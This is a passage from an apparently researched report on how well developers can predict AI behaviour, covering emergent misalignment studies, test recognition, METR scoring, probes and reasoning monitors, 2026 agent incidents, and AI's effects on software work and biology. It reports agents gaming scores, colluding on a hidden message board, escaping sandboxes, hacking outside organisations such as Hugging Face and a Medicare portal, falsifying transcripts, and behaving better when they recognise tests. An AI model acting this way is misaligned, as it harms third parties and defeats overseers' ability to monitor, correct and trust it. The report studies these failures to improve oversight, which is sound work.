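where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the share afterwards. The denominator is the room the model had to get worse. If a model deceives on 50% of the items before training and 70% after, Δ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Zero means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time.

The most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, scored 0.565 on average across all the behaviours and datasets, and the least susceptible, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.001. Size did not explain the difference. Betley had suggested that more powerful models are more vulnerable because they generalise better, which fitted the early OpenAI models but does not fit these eight. The two newest models were the least susceptible, though the researchers saw no consistent trend with release date. They suspect that their fine-tuning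 method had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design, so its low score may be weak evidence that it would resist other kinds of training. Ministral's high score may be partly due to damage to its abilities, which fell by almost seven percentage points.

The benchmark also showed that the rate on the original eight questions tracked the overall amount of misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to the kind of misalignment. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. After fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset, these eight models averaged zero on the original questions even though discrimination had risen by 0.18, so a developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

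Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so another run might give somewhat different numbers. They compared most of the harmful datasets with a matching set of good answers to the same prompts. These controls produced almost no misalignment, which rules out the topics themselves as the cause. But the controls were ordinary good answers, so they do not fully address the point about odd data.

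### Explaining the effect from the original model

Some researchers now argue that the effect is predictable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, to measure how close each of 822 questions was to the average of the planned training data. They did this before any harmful training. After the training, they scored the models' answers for "evilness". Questions closer to the training data drew more evil answers, with a rank correlation between distance and evilness that averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 for the same models before the training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

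The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues report it for the layer of each model where the method worked best, and they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. Their method also failed when they added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning but often changed the answers a great deal. A more elaborate method did better, but it needed evilness scores from the model after training, so it can't be used to forecast behavior before training begins.

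More importantly, distance from a dataset's average predicts which questions will get the worst answers, but not whether the dataset will cause misalignment at all. Some questions lie close to the average of any dataset, so knowing which ones would tell a developer little unless they already suspected the data.

Li and colleagues did identify format as one thing to watch for. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. Most people would not connect format, or answer length, with a model's values.

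Nadaf found more direct evidence of a structure that exists before the harmful training. He had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport, were mostly in the same small part of the model's internal space. When Nadaf blocked this part throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to a model with no harmful training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

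This is strong causal evidence, but only for one model. The blocked model also failed to learn the narrow task, so a developer could not use the method as it stands to keep a wanted skill while removing its side effects. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the result of the educational control in the model's answers. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the same code presented as teaching material did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. A more sensitive measurement, taken at the first step of training, did show a small difference in the expected direction.

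The two explanations partly conflict. Li and colleagues deny that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona, because models they simply told to act evil did not show the same pattern of distance. Nadaf's results suggest that something like a persona is involved. Both could be right if fine-tuning strengthens a character mainly in contexts that resemble the training data, but neither experiment tested this. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have supported each account with different models and data, so nobody can yet say which predicts best.

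More careful pre-training does not seem to prevent harmful fine-tuning from making a model misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers varied the text about AI in four models' pre-training data. Some of the models behaved much better as a result, but all four still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

Researchers therefore understand emergent misalignment better than they did in 2025, but they are less sure how large the effect is. A careful developer would now test for it after any narrow fine-tuning. Researchers still can't predict how much, or in which direction, a new dataset will change a new model's behaviour. They had to run all 104 combinations to find the range from 0.565 to 0.001.

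### From a test result to a prediction

Developers cannot derive a model's behaviour from its training data, so they test for it. A pre-release evaluation starts with a threat, for example that a model working as an agent could break into a company's network. The evaluators turn the threat into a task, such as taking over a simulated network of twenty machines. They then try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, by giving it suitable tools, enough time and several attempts, and sometimes by using a version that does not refuse. Finally, they compare the model's score with a threshold at which the company has said it will add safeguards or hold back the release.

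Each step involves an inference that can be wrong. A simulated network may lack the defenders who would notice an attack on a real one, so a successful attack in the test can overstate the danger. The simulation may also lack the connections to other companies that made the attack on Hugging Face possible, in which case the test understates the danger.

The number of samples limits how much a test can establish when it finds no misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n. The usual emergent misalignment test has 400 answers, 50 to each of eight questions. A perfect result would still be compatible with misbehaviour in 0.75% of answers, or 75,000 answers a day for a product with ten million daily requests.

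Even this is optimistic, because 50 answers to one question are not 50 independent trials. Nadaf therefore counts questions instead of answers. With eight questions and no failures, the same calculation rules out only a model that misbehaves on more than about 31% of questions. The calculation also holds only if the questions resemble those users will ask, and more trials cannot correct for what the set of questions leaves out.

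Weak elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a model. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Its measured performance is therefore only a lower limit on what it can do. A success is much easier to interpret because it shows that the model has the ability.

Some tests are too easy. If every recent model scores nearly 100%, the test can no longer distinguish a modest improvement from a dangerous one. When a test of behaviour is too easy, it is often because it checks for the wrong fault. Rao and colleagues tried a standard benchmark of harmful requests on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal, just as Betley's team learned nothing from asking about napalm. Similarly, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 looked good in the company's tests but not to many users.

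### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It undermines an assumption behind all behavioural tests, that a model will behave in use as it did under observation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an experimental OpenAI training run. Over the run, the share of test cases in which the model's written reasoning referred to being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also found evidence that recognising a test made models less likely to act covertly, so good results may be partly due to models recognising that they are being tested.

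Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it does not recognise as tests and never misbehaves in those it does. If it recognises 20% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.5% and may well release a model that misbehaves twenty times as often in use. The 2025 figure was therefore more a warning about the trend than proof that existing tests had become worthless.

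The true rate of recognition could be higher than 20.6%, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Recognition could also matter less than the rate suggests, because a model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, which is harder than counting remarks. More realistic tests help, but an attack on a bank or a laboratory is difficult to simulate realistically.

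### The three time horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's behaviour can spoil a test of its ability. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work by themselves, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It calls this the model's time horizon, and measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. In June 2026, METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

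Cheating here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks the answer. The value is lowest when cheating counts as failure, highest when it counts as success, and 71 hours under an intermediate treatment.

The values are so far apart because of how METR calculates them. It gives a model many tasks of known length, from minutes to many hours, and fits a curve for the chance of success. In simplified form, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are even, so the success rate is 50%.

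Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.5 and that a model honestly solves 55% of eight-hour tasks. The odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Solving for h gives 8 × 1.22², which is about 12 hours. Now suppose that the model passes another 25% by cheating. Counting these as successes raises the rate to 80% and the odds to 4, so h becomes 8 × 4², or 128 hours, more than ten times the earlier result. METR also has few very long tasks, so at the upper end the curve extends well beyond most of the data.

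None of the three values is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every instance as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it has not done, and a user who needs a working program gains nothing from one that only passes the test. Leaving out the affected attempts avoids both mistakes only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it could not, and it may well cheat more on the ones it could not.

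The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. A government that required extra safeguards for models with time horizons above, say, 40 hours would reach opposite decisions depending on which scoring rule it used. The test did show fairly clearly that the model pursued the score instead of the task often enough to change the result completely. That finding may be more useful than the time horizon for predicting how the model will behave when nobody is checking its work.

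### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. If it succeeded completely, developers would no longer have to infer how a model behaves from a sample of its answers. Researchers are far from a complete explanation, but they can sometimes prove that one part of a mechanism matters. Nadaf did this by blocking the part and then adding it.

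In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for such parts in a small model with three billion parameters. They fine-tuned three copies, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they identified the five attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that contributed most to a pattern associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies. Restoring the five heads to their original state cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Restoring random heads had much less effect.

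The researchers tested this on only nine questions, but the results suggest that different kinds of bad advice work partly through the same components. They also suggest that much of the medical model's misalignment comes from elsewhere, since fixing these heads would still have left more than one in five of its answers misaligned.

Findings from one model may not carry over to another with different training. Li and colleagues found a direction in the activations associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the copy's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Removing the direction they had found in the medical model itself instead reduced the rate to 1.30%.

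Repairs after training are also unreliable. Nadaf tried three ways to edit the harmful structure out of a model's weights (its adjustable internal numbers), but the tendency remained each time. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure re-formed in the part the edit had cleared.

Developers can also train a probe, a simple detector that looks for a pattern in the model's activations, to flag deception while the model is working. A probe that the model's choice of words could not fool would be very useful. However, Gupta and colleagues warn that probes can respond to things that merely tend to accompany deception, such as villainous characters, role-play or talk of high stakes. They tested two existing probes on entirely honest text that had some of these features and found false alarms. A probe that performs well on the examples used to build it may therefore be detecting the subject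 of a conversation rather than whether the model is lying.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this is often the easiest evidence to use. Before a model exploits a flaw in a test, it may write out its plan to do so in plain English. An evaluator can then tell a deliberate shortcut from a mistake, even when the final answers look the same. Developers can also have another model read the reasoning, which makes it practical to look for rare problems across a very large number of tasks.

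But models learn to produce their written reasoning, and it can omit steps or simple work that the model did internally. Suspicious reasoning is therefore good evidence of a problem, while innocent reasoning is much weaker evidence that there is none. Innocent reasoning becomes weaker evidence still if developers reward reasoning that looks good, because a model may learn to change what it writes without changing how it behaves.

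This source of evidence may also be getting worse. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of 2026, became harder to monitor. That affects other measurements too, since the 20.6% figure for evaluation awareness came from what a model wrote. If a later model mentions tests less often, evaluators will have to find out whether it recognises fewer tests or just writes about them less.

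## Incidents that developers discovered late

Another way to judge how well developers understand their models is to measure how long they took, in real incidents, to notice that a model had done something unintended. Companies often take longer still to tell the people affected. That second delay reflects a company's procedures and willingness to talk more than its understanding, so the two delays are best measured separately.

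### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, expecting a fairly subtle change, but the model began to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including one that rewarded the model for the kind of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the model's main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

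OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour mostly gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update before the full release seemed to like it. Their approval was a poor check for flattery, which people often enjoy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no pre-release test measured it, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

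The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over bad behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. The incident was partly a failure of prediction, because nobody had foreseen how the changes would combine. Not testing for flattery was a more ordinary mistake, because the company already knew about the risk. Staff noticed the fault within two days, but it was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT, whereas the incidents of 2026 mostly involved models that the public could not see.

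### The attack on Hugging Face

The hacking tests that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face used a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and expected them to have no contact with each other or with the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

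Many of these agents were working on tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

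This particular attack would have been very hard to predict. A forecaster would have had to know that the agents would pool their work and misunderstand the scoring. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed the danger, since the group reached goals that no agent could have reached alone. The agents also differed, and some found the board, wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical, and took no part.

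OpenAI had several chances to discover the wider problem earlier. Its technical report says that on 8 May an agent in training tried to bypass the block on internet access because its task depended on files it could not reach. By 26 May agents had got online, and around that time an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had caused an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day.

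The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI was lucky to find those credentials when it did, because its investigation began with an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its own systems, not about the intrusion at Hugging Face.

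The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, excluded its own response from their remit and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is worrying because falsified records could hide incidents from people who search them later.

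After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a lawsuit that the state's attorney general filed in November. According to the complaint, another agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before staff intervened. If this is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such events but was still slow to stop them.

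### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while doing ordinary research on medical spending for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a government health institute and failed. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

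Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, did not notice the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company took another month to tell the Australians. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

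On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the flaw on 19 September, and Albanese spoke to reporters about it on 23 September.

About 97 days passed between the intrusion and the public announcement. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for the first 54 days, then spent 30 days investigating before it sent the email. The Australian government dealt with the report during the last 13. Only the first 54 days reflect how well OpenAI understood what its agent had done. Rules requiring faster reporting would have shortened the 30-day investigation period, but could not have helped the company notice the intrusion sooner.

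OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company apologised again at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, where it conceded that it had mishandled its response. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the incident strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.

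### Anthropic, Meta and Google models

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company had misconfigured the tests. If a developer tells a model to attack a simulated company but accidentally connects it to a real one, the model may cause real harm even though it behaves as the developer predicted. A model might also behave badly in a misconfigured test by carrying on after it realises that its target is real.

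*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that Meta's agents also escaped a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems.

The research company Trajectory Labs ran the test involving Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the company asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, for administrators' credentials and internal records. The researchers later moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

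Epoch AI noticed the activity and gave the agents a way to send messages to its staff. Over three hours, Epoch AI recorded 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to access its test records. It could not independently confirm that the agents were running on Gemini. Trajectory Labs had designed the experiment to see how far agents would go when they could not succeed, so the case is weak evidence that persistent misbehaviour is unforeseeable. But the researchers evidently did not expect the agents to leave the copy of the site.

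### How long each discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | On using the updated model | Week of 28 April | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | Email sent 10 September, seen 11 September | 23 September | Information Age, TechRadar, Cyprus Mail |
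| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | By 16 July; OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | OpenAI |
| Three organisations reached by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Anadolu Agency |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 September 2026 | Muncaster |
| Outside organisation reached by Meta's agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 20 September 2026 | Cross |
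| Escape during OpenAI training | 20 September 2026 | Within minutes | Unknown | By 16 November | IBTimes UK |
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October 2026 | Unknown for Google | Unknown | By 16 November | AndreyEx |

These delays probably understate the problem, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. An intrusion from early 2026 that is still undiscovered would already have a longer delay than any in the table. Half the cases also lack the date when the developer learned of the incident, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies were quicker than OpenAI.

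### Why the cases give no rate

A list of incidents does not show how often models misbehave, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Cross cites one study that counted those runs too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, that result is consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The figure applies only to the tasks and models in the study.

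The rate across all of a company's runs could be far lower. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of its agents. If a review of a billion runs had found 80, the rate would be less than one in ten million, roughly a million times lower than in the British study. Both figures could be correct, because many training tasks give an agent little reason or opportunity to break out. The review may also have missed incidents. A company that buys an agent cannot learn from either figure how often the agent will misbehave in the company's own work.

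Developers also disclose incidents selectively. According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 incidents public when California sued. The allegations are unproven, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, many more than the well-known ones. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

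Anthropic told the Australian hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies seldom announce that a search found nothing. The result is useful evidence, but it covers only one country's government systems, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks.

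### Negligence or unpredictability

Some critics think these incidents mainly show carelessness. California accuses OpenAI of inadequate testing and safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, also points to gaps in monitoring and governance.

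OpenAI's findings provide much of the evidence for this view. The company already had systems that monitored models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may somewhat overstate what monitoring would have caught at the time, because OpenAI improved the system after learning what to look for. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make the agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests.

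OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of the safeguards, since it could not measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to. But this does not justify leaving out the monitors, since staff can watch a model without making it less capable.

Developers have also known for at least a decade about this general kind of behaviour, in which models find unintended ways to get high scores. OpenAI gives the example of a boat-racing agent that circled to collect targets instead of finishing the race. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI could have measured these increases before July, but found them when it examined the run later.

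But carelessness does not explain everything. OpenAI believes the agents began communicating secretly because they generalised from training in which it had let them work together. This resembles emergent misalignment, which developers still cannot reliably predict. The agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards but had not asked the agent to hack anything, and few people would expect a question about medical spending to lead to a break-in. Still, about three weeks earlier, a team at OpenAI had seen agents getting around their internet restrictions.

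On balance, negligence explains the late discovery of the Hugging Face attack better than unpredictability does. OpenAI could not have been expected to foresee the target or the agents' odd motive, but it knew enough to monitor them and investigate the warnings properly. Unpredictability better explains why the agents began to cooperate at all. These explanations support different remedies. If the problem is only that developers fail to use the precautions they have, a regulator could require them to do so without halting development. The case for slowing down is stronger if new kinds of behaviour keep appearing despite those precautions. The escape on 20 September is some evidence that this is happening, because OpenAI had already strengthened its security, and its monitoring detected the escape within minutes but did not prevent it.

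## Predicting effects on work, science and society

A model's effects on society depend on what it can do, who uses it and how others respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model halves the time needed for tasks that make up 30% of a job, and that 40% of the people in that job use it. The occupation saves 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 6%, of its working time. Employment could still rise, because cheaper work can attract more customers. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds flaws in software, so it helps a company that repairs its programs within days but endangers one that takes months.

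Researchers have studied these steps most closely in software development, where workers adopted AI early and leave a record of almost everything they produce.

### From written code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They measured output at stages including lines of code, commits (recorded sets of changes), pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review) and releases (packaged versions for users).

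AI coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. Developers who had adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code as before. Their commits rose by 180%, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They use a standard formula from economics, in which the output of each stage depends on what arrives from the previous stage, X, and on human effort, H. With equal weights, the formula is

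Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and the inputs are poor substitutes.

Suppose code (X), human effort (H) and software output (Y) all start at 1. If X rises to 2.8, as commits did, and H stays the same, Y rises to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise Y only to 1.26. With X at 2.8 and 20% more human effort, Y reaches 1.47. The equal weights are invented, so the figures illustrate only the pattern that the human stages limit software output once code is plentiful.

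A forecaster therefore needs to know which stage is slowest, as well as how well the model writes code. Although the effect on releases is small, output could rise quickly after years of modest gains if models became able to review code reliably. This possibility is a reason for caution about the argument that slow adoption gives governments time.

People do not necessarily use more software when more is produced. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need longer to find the good ones.

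The developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so just as they were about to take on more work. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by comparing their autocomplete results with an earlier field experiment. They could not observe software that companies write for internal use, and could judge quality only from ratings and downloads.

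Some evidence suggests that software quality has suffered. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers produced more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than output. Faros AI sells products for monitoring engineering teams, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and its customers may not be typical.

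### A forecast with the wrong sign

METR ran a controlled test of how well people predict AI's effect on their own work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. When they could use AI, the developers mostly worked with Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

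The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. The measured effect was a 19% increase, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, after adjusting for differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks being compared. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

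Outside experts did worse, although they had a detailed description of the study and the researchers offered to pay them for accuracy. On average, 34 economists predicted a time saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. The developers misjudged AI's effect on their work but were fairly good at estimating which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

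Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI helped them less, and the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often made major changes to the code they kept. They were also too optimistic about AI, so they used it on tasks where it did not help. The researchers warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, and said that more reliable models might soon speed up even these developers.

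METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. For more recent tools, these estimates replace the 19% slowdown found in the first trial, though better models have appeared since.

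METR considers even the newer estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment tended to miss the work where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

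METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They typically reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The difference makes sense because people do more low-value tasks when AI makes those tasks quick. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged themselves in the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

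The typical respondent expected that by March 2027, AI would make their work 2.5 times as valuable as it would be without AI. Planning around that number would be unwise. But the evidence as a whole suggests that AI tools now help experienced programmers, which no one would have expected from the 2025 trial alone.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Developers and governments worry that models could help people with no training make a biological weapon. Frontier models already outperform experts on written tests about laboratory methods, but a person with good instructions can still fail in the lab. Before 2026, hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten or fewer participants.

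Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Everyone attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic code. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the core sequence of tasks.

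Only four participants with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five without AI (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

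The interval includes both a moderate reduction in success and an increase of more than two and a half times. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. It also shows that high scores on written tests are a poor predictor of success in a laboratory. Later models could have a quite different effect, as they did for METR's programmers within a year.

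The average may also be the wrong measure of the danger from weapons. A company buying a coding tool cares about the typical employee, but a government worried about weapons has to consider the most capable and persistent of many possible attackers. A trial of 153 volunteers over a fixed number of weeks will rarely include such a person.

### Has AI reduced hiring of young workers?

Forecasts about jobs are hard to check because researchers disagree about what has already happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million employees from ADP, an American payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and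 rose by about 10% in the other three.

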